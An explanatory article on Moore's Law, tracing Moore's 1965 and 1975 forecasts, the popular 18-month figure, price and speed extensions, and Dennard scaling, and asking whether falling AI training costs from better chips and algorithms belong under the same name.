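# Moore's Law and whether efficiency gains in AI training belong to it

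## What makes an AI model cheaper to train?

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, made an early version of it in 1965, and people have since stretched the name to cover faster processors and cheaper computing. Over the past decade or so, the cost of training an AI model to a given standard has also fallen, both because chips do each calculation more cheaply and because better training methods need fewer calculations to get the same result. People disagree about whether the name Moore's Law should cover both.

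### Transistors and chips

A transistor is a microscopic switch. *The Transistor, Explained* (Intel, 2024) describes how the common type works. Current enters at one end and leaves at the other, and a gate sits on top of the channel between them. A voltage on the gate pulls electric charge into the channel, which lets current flow; without the voltage, no current flows. The on and off states stand for 1 and 0. Engineers wire a handful of transistors into a logic gate, which might switch on only when both of its inputs are on, and then wire logic gates into circuits that do arithmetic. A basic adder takes fewer than 30 transistors, and a modern processor has billions.

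An integrated circuit, or chip, is a small flat piece of silicon that carries transistors, other components such as resistors and capacitors, and the wiring between them. The manufacturer makes many transistors at once by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer, adding or removing material according to the pattern, and repeating this with further patterns until rows of transistors cover the wafer. If the transistors are smaller, more of them fit on a wafer, and each one costs less as long as the cost of processing the wafer does not rise as fast.

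### Counting the work in a training run

The work of training is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (Our World in Data, 2026) uses petaFLOP, or units of 10¹⁵ FLOP. FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easily confused with FLOP, measures speed rather than the amount of work.

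Most of this arithmetic goes into adjusting a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected units, in which a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm measures the errors in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce them. For a large language model, the examples are pieces of text, and there can be trillions of them.

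A run's training compute is the total FLOP it uses. There are two ways to calculate it, and the more direct one is to count operations. For each token (a word or part of a word), the network uses each weight about once, which takes one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the corrections to the weights takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more FLOP. The total is about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a model with a billion weights that trains on ten billion tokens needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

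The other way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware. *Estimation*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the example of iGPT-L, an OpenAI image model whose training took roughly 2,500 days of work on a single V100 chip. That chip has a top speed of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Large runs typically reach only 30–50% of top speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so Epoch AI assumed 30%. Multiplying the four numbers gives about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

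Training compute, as Epoch AI defines it in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, normally covers only the final version of a system. It excludes failed experiments and researchers' salaries, so a model can become much cheaper to train in this sense while the project that produced it becomes more expensive.

### Holding the result still

A fall in training cost means little unless the models compared perform equally well, so researchers choose a fixed score on a benchmark, or standard test. One such score is 79.1% on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, reached that score. For language models, the target is often a given average error in predicting the next word of a text.

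Yearly improvements in scores are hard to compare because, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, scores come in different units and equal gains are not equally hard. Going from 89% to 94% accuracy cuts errors by a bit under half, while going from 94.99% to 99.99%, also a five-point gain, cuts them about 500-fold. Measuring the FLOP needed to reach a fixed score avoids this problem, though somebody still has to choose the score.

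Algorithmic efficiency is how few FLOP a training method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) expresses it as a ratio, so one method is twice as efficient as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. Some writers also include memory or running time. The idea is older than AI. To sort a million items, a simple method that compares every item with every other takes on the order of 10¹² steps, and a good one takes about 2 × 10⁷. Training has no exact answer, as sorting does, and no measure of difficulty as obvious as the length of a list, so researchers compare training methods at a fixed level of performance.

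### FLOP needed times dollars per FLOP

The cost of a training run is then a product:

cost to reach a fixed performance = FLOP needed × dollars per FLOP

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions, with hardware turning dollars into operations and algorithms turning operations into performance. Training gets cheaper when a better chip lowers the dollars per FLOP, even with an old algorithm, or when a better algorithm lowers the number of FLOP needed, even on chips already in the data centre.

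Dollars per FLOP has parts of its own. The usual measure of what a chip offers for its price is price-performance, the FLOP/s that one dollar of hardware buys, and it splits like this:

FLOP/s per dollar = transistors per dollar × FLOP/s per transistor

Suppose a chip costs $10,000, has 50 billion transistors and runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A dollar then buys 5 million transistors, each contributing 2,000 FLOP/s, for a total of 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Now suppose a designer rearranges the same 50 billion transistors, giving more of them to multiplication and fewer to functions that AI training rarely uses, and the speed doubles. Price-performance also doubles, although the transistor count and the price are unchanged. If Moore's Law is a law about transistors, it covers only the number of transistors per dollar, so it does not include this gain.

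A more expensive chip can make training cheaper. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but Epoch AI estimates its performance at roughly 200 times the P100's, so each calculation is far cheaper.

Converting price-performance into dollars per FLOP also requires knowing how long the chip stays in use and how much of its top speed the software achieves. A $30,000 chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that runs for four years at 40% of that speed does about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. Software that raised the 40% to 50% would make each FLOP a fifth cheaper without a new chip or any change in the number of FLOP needed. Published price-performance figures mostly ignore such gains. For example, the chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which covers GPUs (graphics processing units, the main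 type of chip for AI training), uses theoretical top speed and inflation-adjusted purchase price, and leaves out electricity and cooling.

Some improvements are hard to classify as either hardware or software. Chips can multiply 16-bit numbers faster than the more precise 32-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts either multiplication as the same number of FLOP. Switching to shorter numbers therefore makes each FLOP cheaper, which counts as a hardware gain. But the switch only helps if the training algorithm can tolerate the rounding. Pilz and colleagues treat the move to shorter formats as a mixture of hardware and software progress, which seems right.

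### A worked example

In this invented example, training a model to a fixed test score at first takes 8 × 10²² FLOP, and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP. Four years later, a dollar buys four times as many FLOP because of new chips, and a new training method reaches the same score with an eighth as many.

| | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 × 10²² | 10¹⁷ | $800,000 |
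| New chips, old method | 8 × 10²² | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $200,000 |
| Old chips, new method | 10²² | 10¹⁷ | $100,000 |
| New chips, new method | 10²² | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $25,000 |

The savings multiply: 4 × 8 = 32, and the cost falls by a factor of 32.

The dollar savings due to the chips depend on whether the lab adopts the chips or the new method first. If it buys the chips first, they save $600,000 and the method saves another $175,000. If it adopts the method first, the method saves $700,000 and the chips save only $75,000. Counting in doublings avoids this problem. The chips' factor of 4 is two doublings and the method's factor of 8 is three, in either order, so the chips account for two of the five doublings.

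### Doubling times

Most claims about Moore's Law come as a doubling time, the time that a quantity growing at a constant rate takes to double. The arithmetic is:

gain = 2^(elapsed time ÷ doubling time)

A quantity that doubles every 24 months doubles five times in ten years, so it grows by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. With a doubling time of 18 months, the ten-year factor is about 100, and with 12 months it is 1,024. Likewise, a cost that halves every 24 months falls to 1/32 of its starting value in ten years.

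The doubling time is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings in the observed gain. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, so a quantity that grew tenfold in five years had a doubling time of about 18 months. A doubling time calculated from two points is an average, and it would be the same if the whole gain had come in one jump. Showing that there was a steady trend takes more points.

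When two gains multiply, their doublings add. In the example above the chips doubled every 24 months and the method every 16, which makes five doublings in 48 months, or one every 9.6 months. In general:

1 ÷ combined doubling time = 1 ÷ chip doubling time + 1 ÷ algorithm doubling time

The combined doubling time is always shorter than either of the two separate ones. The 32-fold gain that took four years in the example would take ten years with improvements in chips alone. So anyone who quotes a doubling time for "AI progress" needs to say which gains it includes.

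### Effective compute

If the lab in the example still wants to spend $800,000 after four years, it can buy 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, four times as many as before, and each does eight times as much as under the old method. Effective compute combines these gains by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Here it is 8 × 3.2 × 10²³, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in base-year terms. OpenAI compares this calculation to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

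Paying $25,000 for the old result is what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, which lets more people train a model of a given quality. Paying $800,000 for a better result is the performance effect. Developers at the frontier have mostly chosen better results and raised their budgets as well, so the largest training runs have become more expensive while any fixed result has become cheaper.

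Effective compute is less well defined than training compute. Its base year is arbitrary, so only ratios between two figures mean anything. It also rests on a comparison that people don't usually run, which Hernandez and Brown describe as asking how much it would have cost to "scale up" the older methods, with more compute, more data and some tuning, until they matched the newer ones. That question is sensible for a modest gap, but for a large one the older methods might need an astronomical amount of compute, and Hernandez and Brown doubt that such a number has much meaning. An algorithm's advantage may also depend on the size of the training run, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes. If so, a method that saves a factor of eight in a small run might save more or less in a large one, and multiplying the large run's compute by eight would be wrong.

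## What did Gordon Moore claim in 1965 and 1975?

For its 35th anniversary in April 1965, the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the chip industry's next ten years. Chips were a few years old. The military bought most of them, because a chip cost more than the same circuit wired from separate parts, and many engineers doubted that this would change. Moore used a cost curve to argue that chips would become the cheap way to build electronics, and he recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that this was the main point he wanted to make to engineers.

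### The cheapest number of components

Moore counted components, meaning the transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors on a chip. Early chips often had more resistors than transistors. One of Fairchild's first had four transistors and six resistors.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how the number of components on a chip affects the cost of each one. A simple chip with 20 components needs about the same piece of silicon and the same package as one with 10, so the cost per component roughly halves. But a fuller chip has more places where a flaw in the silicon does damage, so the yield, or share of chips that work, falls as components are added. At some point the wasted chips cost more than the extra components save.

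A simple formula, which is not Moore's own, gives the shape of the curve. Suppose a chip costs C to make whether or not it works, and a share Y(n) of the chips with n components work. Then:

cost per working component = C ÷ (n × Y(n))

If Y(n) = e^(−n/50), so that each extra component lowers the yield by about 2%, the cost per component is 0.12C at 10 components, 0.054C at 50 and 0.27C at 200. The lowest cost per component is at 50. If cleaner manufacturing then halves the risk that each component adds, the minimum moves to 100 components, at half the previous cost per component. So as manufacturing improves, the cost per component falls and the number of components that minimizes it rises.

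Critics at the time thought yields would collapse long before that. Manufacturers threw away 80 to 90% of the transistors they made, and if each of eight transistors has an independent one-in-five chance of working, all eight work about three times in a million. But the failures were not independent, as Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Flaws take up space, and one flaw can ruin two neighbouring transistors at once. A chip with eight transistors had about the same yield as transistors made singly.

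Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 10 components in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make as in 1965. On those figures, the whole chip would cost twice as much as the 1965 chip and have 20 times as many components.

### From 64 components to 65,000

For the ten-year forecast, Moore drew a second graph, which plotted the component counts of five Fairchild devices against time. The earliest was a single transistor from 1959, the first of the flat type that made practical chips possible, and the latest was a laboratory device with about 60 components that the company was about to introduce. Each step up the vertical axis was a doubling, and the points lay close to a straight line that rose one step a year, from 2⁰ = 1 component in 1959 to 2⁶ = 64 in 1965. Moore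 extended the line by ten more doublings, to 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and wrote that the cheapest chip of 1975 would have 65,000 components.

His other numbers fit yearly doubling only loosely. Going from 10 components to 50 in three years means a doubling every 15 or 16 months, and the 1,000 he expected for 1970 is about half the 2,048 (2¹¹) that the line gives. Moore called the rate "roughly a factor of two per year" and thought it somewhat uncertain beyond the short term. Thirty years later he said he had not expected much precision.

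The cost curve describes the cheapest chip, while the second graph plots devices that Fairchild had built. Moore treated the two as the same thing. In a 1995 talk, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, he explained that costs rise so steeply past the minimum that the most complex chip on sale should not be much more complex than the cheapest one. That was plausible in 1965, when the laboratory device had 60 components and he estimated the minimum at 50.

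### Why this is not a claim about density

In 1965, Moore claimed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component would double every year. His claim was not about the largest number that could fit on a chip. A manufacturer in 1965 could have made chips with several times 50 components by accepting more waste.

People also often describe Moore's Law as a law about density. The two quantities are related like this:

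components per chip = chip area × components per unit of area

The number of components on a chip can grow because chips get bigger, because components sit closer together, or both. Moore argued that density was not an obstacle. Manufacturers could already place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch. At that spacing, the 65,000 components he predicted for 1975 would need about a quarter of a square inch, and the wafers of the day were an inch or more across. So he thought the industry could reach that number without drawing finer lines, if it packed components closely and raised yields. To raise yields, he thought, "only the engineering effort is needed."

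Moore was less sure that large chips would always be worth making. Near the end of the article, he wrote that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged chips.

### The three factors in 1975

Moore left Fairchild to co-found Intel in 1968. At an engineering conference in 1975, he reviewed his forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He plotted some of the most complex chips since 1965, and they lay fairly close to his line. The most recent was a memory chip that held 16,384 bits in a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores each bit as a small packet of electric charge and passes the packets along a row of electrodes.

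He then tried to work out where the growth since 1959 had come from. The most complex chips had grown about 20-fold in area, as manufacturers reduced the number of flaws and could afford to make larger chips. Lines had also narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Halving the width and spacing of lines lets four times as many components fit in the same area, so a fivefold reduction lets 25 times as many fit. A trend line through his data gave a factor of 32 for the whole period. Larger chips and finer lines together accounted for a factor of 640. Yearly doubling over 16 years required about 65,000, which left a factor of about 100. Moore credited this to "circuit and device" improvements, which he also called cleverness.

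| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 |
| All three | about 65,000 | 16 |

Cleverness mostly meant wasting less space. Wiring and the structures that kept neighbouring components electrically apart took up much of the surface of early chips, and engineers found ways to shrink both. Metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistors, a newer type, also allowed tighter packing. These gains came from better design on the same silicon with lines of the same width, so they are the part of Moore's account most like gains from better algorithms.

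Density reflects both the finer lines and the cleverness, so by Moore's figures it rose about 3,200-fold in the 16 years. It doubled about every 16 months, while the component count doubled every 12. In his 2002 history *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi criticizes the popular version of the law, which counts transistors per square inch, for leaving out the growth in chip size that Moore included.

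### Why he changed the rate

Moore thought that clever design could do little more to pack components tightly, citing the CCD chip. Its working areas sat side by side, with no electrical contacts inside the array, so there was almost no empty space left to remove. He guessed that better packing could add at most another factor of four, or two doublings, compared with nearly seven doublings since 1959. He saw no such limit near for the other two factors. He did not consider flaws in silicon fundamental, and he expected no basic problem with finer lines until they reached about a micrometre.

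Without cleverness, the growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines. Moore attributed about half of the past doublings to these, so he halved the rate and forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. By his own figures, larger chips and finer lines had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months, which is slightly faster than his forecast. In 1995 Moore noted that their share was "more like 60 percent", but that he hadn't thought the data good enough to insist on the difference. He also thought the rate he had calculated would have matched the following twenty years better than the one he announced.

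Moore got the timing wrong as well. He expected yearly doubling to last about five more years because he knew Intel was preparing CCD memories with 64,000 and 256,000 bits. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from a chip's packaging could wipe out stored bits. CCDs were especially sensitive, and the larger memories never went on sale. Doubling slowed almost immediately, so Moore's forecast for the following years was too high, although he had the new rate about right.

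### How good was the 1965 forecast?

In 1965, Moore forecast that a chip would have 65,000 components by 1975. The 16,384-bit CCD had about 32,000, since Moore counted two components for each bit. Mack calls the forecast "only a factor of two off," which is impressive for a line through five points. The number of components had doubled nine times in ten years, or about once every 13 months, rather than the ten times Moore forecast.

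Tuomi disagrees, and he objects mostly to what Moore did in 1975. One objection is that Moore's 1965 forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he tested it against the most complex chips on the market without drawing a new cost curve. The CCD was probably not the cheapest chip per component, since Intel sold it for only a few months. Intel's 8080 processor, a much more successful product from the same period, had 4,500 transistors.

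Moore's explanation about the steepness of the cost curve partly answers this. It is a good reason to expect the two numbers to be close, but it doesn't show that they were close in 1975, when different kinds of chip had very different costs. The choice of date matters too. Tuomi notes that 16-kilobit chips of DRAM, the ordinary type of memory, were available in 1976 but sold in the largest numbers in 1983. Neither date is quite right for Moore's purpose, because a new chip is usually expensive at first, and by the time it sells most, a larger chip may already be cheaper per component. The chip with the lowest cost per component probably reached 32,000 components between those dates, which would make the original forecast early by more than Mack's factor of two suggests.

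Tuomi's second objection, which is correct, is that Moore's three factors multiply to the component count of a chip that did not exist. Moore calculated the factor of 100 from the number of components the 1975 chip "should have" had under annual doubling, and the real chip had half as many. With the real count of 32,000, the factor for cleverness falls from about 100 to about 50, or from 6.7 doublings to 5.7. Its share of the growth falls only from 42% to 38%, so the case for a slower rate hardly changes.

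Another weakness of the figure for cleverness is that Moore never measured it directly. It was what remained after he divided out chip area and line width, so any error in those two affected it. If the factor for finer lines was 25, as the widths alone suggest, and not 32, the factor for cleverness grows by more than a quarter. The number 100 therefore deserves little trust. Moore's argument that cleverness was running out is better supported, because it depended on how little empty space the CCD had left, which an engineer could see in the layout.

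Later writers have also disagreed about how much of the increase Moore left to cleverness. Mollick (2006), a management scholar who wrote a history of the law, attributes a little over two-thirds of the increase to area and finer lines, while Tuomi attributes two-thirds to cleverness. By Moore's own factors, counted in doublings, cleverness accounts for about two-fifths, which supports neither estimate.

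### The curve as a limit

In a January 1979 talk, *Are We Really Ready for VLSI?* (Moore, 1979), Moore now described his curve as an "envelope". Its points were the most complex chips on sale, and most other chips were well below it. VLSI, or very large-scale integration, was the industry's name for the coming chips with 100,000 components or more. Few of the products Intel had introduced in 1977 and 1978 were near what he called the "Moore's Law" limit, and many fell short of it by large factors.

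The graph had no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained that hardly any product in those years came near the limit, because manufacturers couldn't think of complex chips that enough customers would buy. Larger chips needed more connections than their packages could hold, and each tended to suit only one customer's machine. He remembered discussing how to design and make several hundred new types of chip a week, in batches of 10 to 100. Pocket calculators and memory rescued the industry. A calculator needed only four chips and sold in large numbers, and every computer needed memory. Mollick points out that the graph would look much less regular if it included the ordinary chips of 1965–68. The smooth line up to 1975 is therefore partly due to the choice of points, although that choice makes sense if the line is meant to show the limit.

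In 1979, Moore thought that the same problem was returning and that design would be the bottleneck. The person-months needed to define, design and lay out a complex chip were doubling every two and two-thirds years. The cost of a person-month was also rising about 10% a year, so the cost of designing a chip doubled about every two years. The number of components per chip was now doubling every two years too, so the design cost per component stayed the same. Manufacturing cost per chip hardly depended on complexity, so manufacturing cost per component kept falling.

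The 1965 cost curve had no term for design. With one added, and leaving yield aside, it looks like this:

cost per component = (manufacturing cost per chip + design cost ÷ chips sold) ÷ components per chip

A hypothetical chip with 10,000 components costs $20 to manufacture and $1 million to design, and sells 100,000 copies. Manufacturing costs 0.2 cents per component and design costs 0.1 cents. Four years later, the chip has 40,000 components and costs $4 million to design, while its manufacturing cost and sales are unchanged. Manufacturing now costs 0.05 cents per component, but design still costs 0.1 cents, which is most of the total. Design cost per component can fall only if companies design more efficiently or sell more copies of each chip. Moore joked that if the industry didn't solve its design problem, it might look back on the period and say "thanks for the memories." He expected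 that only memory chips might use the maximum complexity, because they sold in such large quantities.

### How the name stuck

Moore credited the name "Moore's Law" to Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology who had consulted for Fairchild, and dated it to some time after the 1975 speech. Mead told the Los Angeles Times, for *Better, Cheaper Chips*, that he thought he had first used the name in a casual conversation with a writer. In a later interview, quoted on Caltech's *Media* page about him, he wasn't sure whether he or the writer, Waller, had come up with it, but said "it came out in the article and it stuck."

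The term's written record begins a little later. Goncharoff (2015), in *Moore's Law*, a post to a mailing list on word history, found a 1976 paper co-written by Mead that refers to Moore's work several times without using the term. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example is from a 1977 *Science* article by Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel. By then Moore had already given up yearly doubling, so the name has covered two different rates for as long as it has been in print, neither of them the 18-month figure that many people quote.

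Noyce's article also reprinted Moore's 1975 graph with a shorter label. Mollick noticed that Moore had described the graph as showing "complex integrated circuits", while the label in Noyce's article was only "circuit complexity". Noyce did not mention that Moore had picked chips near the limit, so a reader would have thought that chips in general had followed the line for nearly twenty years.

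## How did Moore's Law come to mean speed, computing power and price?

By the 1990s people were using Moore's name for claims about what computers could do and what they cost. The 1997 Scientific American interview *Gordon E. Moore* introduces his 1965 forecast as a doubling of the devices on a microchip "(and hence the potential power of a computer)". That inference from the number of devices to the power of the whole machine depends on how fast the transistors switch and how well designers and programmers use them, and Moore's cost curve covered neither.

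### The 18-month version

The most quoted version of the law gives a doubling time of 18 months, a figure that owes a lot to Intel's marketing. Dave House, a former Intel manager, explained it at a museum event that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed. A doubling of transistors every two years "wasn't very useful in selling microprocessors", he said, but it allowed performance to double about every 18 months, so Intel promoted that number. People then repeated it as the doubling time for transistors. House said he had always called the performance figure a corollary to Moore's Law. Moore, on stage with him, agreed and joked that House deserved the credit.

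Moore, quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, said House got 18 months by combining two trends: the number of transistors doubled every two years, and the transistors were also getting faster. "I never said 18 months," Moore added, which is true of transistor counts. He did make a prediction like House's about performance, in a 1997 speech found by Tuomi, where he expected Intel's processors to double in performance every 18 to 24 months. In April 2002, Intel's own website wrongly stated that Moore's 1965 paper had predicted a doubling of transistors every 18 months.

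The journalist Tom Halfhill had suggested in Microprocessor Report (2004) that people instead got the number by averaging Moore's 12 months and his later 24. House's account deserves more weight because he was there, although some people may have reached the number by averaging.

House's arithmetic treats performance as the number of transistors times their speed. The usual measure of speed is the clock rate, the number of steps a processor takes per second. If the number of transistors doubles every 24 months and the clock rate every 72, performance doubles every 18, since 1/24 + 1/72 = 1/18. Tuomi doubts that the 18-month figure came from this sum, because it was already common in the 1980s, when clock rates were rising slowly. But in his own data, the clock rates of desktop computers rose about fourfold in the decade from 1976. That is one doubling every 60 months, which would make performance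 double about every 17 months. The sum's weak assumption is that a chip with twice as many transistors does twice as much work.

The popular figure of 18 months is too fast for transistor counts on processors. Starting from 50 components in 1965, Halfhill calculated that a chip in 2004 would have 27.4 trillion transistors if counts doubled every 12 months, 3.3 billion if they doubled every 18 months, and 37 million if they doubled every 24 months. Intel's Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors that year, and its much more expensive Itanium 2 had 592 million. Those counts imply doubling times since 1965 of about 22 and 20 months, respectively. At the museum event, Moore estimated a doubling time of about 21 months since 1975. Memory chips have doubled about every 18 months, according to Mack in IEEE Spectrum, because a large array of identical transistors is easier to design than a processor.

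### Processing power

Tuomi describes how people extended the law to the processing power of a chip, the computing power of a whole computer, and the price of computing power, usually with the 18-month figure in each case. He tested these three claims, and the older one about transistor counts, against historical data.

He fitted trends to the transistor counts of Intel's processors. The counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, which began in 1971. They doubled about every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II.

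Part of this slowdown comes from where Intel put the cache, a fast memory that holds recently used data. In the Pentium Pro and Pentium II, much of the cache sat on a separate chip in the same package, so it didn't add to the processor's transistor count. The count jumped when Intel moved the cache onto the processor. One Celeron model had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and a version with on-chip cache had 19 million a few months later. Tuomi's figures run from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, a doubling about every 24 or 25 months. Moore's two-year rate was therefore right on average, though the real pace was much slower for years at a time.

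Processing power is how much information a chip handles per second, which depends on the task as well as the number of components. Tuomi used MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to measure it for Intel processors up to 1995. By that measure, processing power rose about tenfold per decade, doubling about every three years, which is half the advertised rate.

As he points out, MIPS is a poor measure because one instruction may process a single bit or a thousand. Intel's first microprocessor handled 4 bits at a time and its processors of the early 1990s handled 32, so MIPS probably understates the growth. His data also mix top models with cheap ones. They show that the 18-month claim had little evidence behind it, but not that it was false.

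More transistors make faster processors possible. The Intel 8088 in the first IBM personal computers took about 12 clock cycles to carry out an average instruction, while processors around 2002 could carry out three or more instructions per cycle. Designers achieved much of this by using transistors for cache and for extra units that work in parallel. How much speed extra transistors add depends on whether designers can find good uses for them.

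### Whole computers and their software

Computing power, meaning what a whole computer can do, also depends on memory, disks and programs. Links between a processor and its external memory are often about ten times slower than connections within the chip, so a program that constantly fetches data from that memory may gain little from a faster processor.

Better software can make a computer faster without any change to its chips. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, can arrange the work so that more of the chip is busy at once. Tuomi calls innovations in compilers a main driver of processing power. SPEC, an organisation that workstation makers set up in 1988 to publish standard speed tests, had to revise its tests in 1992, partly because manufacturers had written compilers tuned to them. So people who applied Moore's Law to computing power were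 already counting some gains from software.

Software can also use up the gains. Wirth's law is the informal rule that "software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster". Moore similarly complained that many things took longer on his 196-megahertz computer with Windows 95 than on a 60-megahertz one with Windows 3.1. Tuomi concludes that there is no well-defined measure by which computing power in general has grown exponentially. To measure computing power, someone has to choose a task, just as researchers have to choose a benchmark to measure the efficiency of AI training.

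### The price of computing

The price version of Moore's Law depends on the market as well as on chips. A cheaper chip lowers the price of a computer only if competition makes sellers pass on the saving, and the price also covers the screen, disk and keyboard. Because computers also keep improving, economists estimate how much buyers pay for extra memory or speed, then use those estimates to work out how much the price of a computer of unchanged quality has fallen.

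Tuomi reviewed these studies and found that, around 1990, the evidence was that quality-adjusted prices had been falling 20 to 30% a year. He converted this to a halving every 45 or 32 months and rejected the 18-month claim. But his conversion is wrong. Something that grows 20% a year takes about 46 months to double, while a price that falls 20% a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls 30% a year halves in 23. The same mistake affects his figures for desktop computers:

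| Period | Yearly fall in price | Tuomi's halving time | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

The 18-month claim was therefore far too optimistic for the 1980s, as Tuomi thought, but on these figures it was almost exactly right for 1989–1999 as a whole. This result depends on the price index, though. Another estimate Tuomi cites has prices falling only 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, or halving about every 45 months, and some methods even showed prices rising. Prices of microprocessors alone fell about 35% a year from 1985 to 1996, or halved every 19 months, but the yearly fall ranged from 12% to 66%, so those data don't show a steady 18-month trend.

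### Why smaller transistors were also faster

The extensions seemed harmless because almost everything improved together, so it hardly mattered which measure the law described. Moore said in his 1995 talk that "by making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously." Smaller transistors were faster, used less power and cost less, and putting more of a system on one chip made it more reliable.

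The physical reason is a set of design rules known as Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) described how to shrink a transistor without spoiling it. Engineers divide every dimension by the same factor, κ (kappa), including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate. They also divide the voltages by κ and multiply the concentration of impurities, which give the silicon its electrical properties, by κ.

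Voltage and distance shrink together, so the electric field, which is voltage per unit of distance, stays the same. The current falls by a factor of κ. Switching the next transistor takes a charge equal to capacitance times voltage. Both fall by κ, so the charge falls by κ². The smaller current therefore delivers this charge in 1/κ of the time. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ², as much as the area does.

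| Property of the transistor | Change | If κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Switching time | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Power | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Energy per switch | 1/κ³ | 0.36 |
| Power per unit of chip area | unchanged | 1 |

Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with κ = 5. They shortened the channel from 5 micrometres to about 1 and thinned the insulator from 1,000 ångströms to 200. The smaller transistor's measured behaviour was very similar to the larger one's on voltage and current scales a fifth the size, but electrons moved about 10% less easily through its silicon, which had more impurities.

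If density doubles every 24 months under these rules, κ is about 1.41 for each doubling. The same area of silicon then has twice as many transistors, each 41% faster, so it can do 2.8 times as much switching without producing more heat. At that rate, switching capacity doubles every 16 months, close to House's 18. Inferring raw switching speed from transistor counts was therefore sound, as long as the extra transistors came from shrinking and the voltage fell in proportion. The inference doesn't hold for transistors added by making the chip larger, since these are no faster and increase power consumption.

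### Leakage, heat and the end of Dennard scaling

In 1974, Dennard and colleagues also identified a property that does not scale. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and this leakage depends exponentially on how far the gate voltage is below the threshold, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by less than a tenth of a volt can increase leakage tenfold, however small the transistor is. They noted that dividing the chip's absolute temperature by κ could help. For κ = 5, that would mean running it at roughly −213 °C, and the cooling would upset the scaling of the current. They decided that engineers would have to accept the problem.

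Leakage mattered little at first, because the larger transistor in the 1974 experiment had a threshold of about 2 volts. By the mid-2000s, supply voltages were down to 1 to 1.2 volts, and leakage was a significant part of a fast processor's power. Engineers couldn't lower the threshold much further without causing too much leakage, and lowering only the supply voltage would have made the transistors slow, so supply voltages almost stopped falling.

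The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock rate. If the transistor shrinks by a factor of κ at constant voltage and the clock rate rises by the same factor, its power stays the same while its area falls by κ². With κ = 1.4, the heat per unit of area doubles, and it still rises by 40% if the clock rate stays the same. Moore told the museum audience that one of Intel's engineers had plotted the trend in power density, which passed that of a nuclear reactor and would have reached that of the sun's surface within a few years. In an interview with Engineer Live, he gave this as the reason for the emphasis on chips with two or more processors, called cores.

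Clock rates levelled off around 2005. Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors largely for more cores, which help only if programmers can divide up the work. If a tenth of a program's work has to run in sequence, eight cores make it at most 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/8) ≈ 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Since the mid-2000s, then, inferring speed from transistor counts has also required an assumption about how much of a program's work can be divided among cores.

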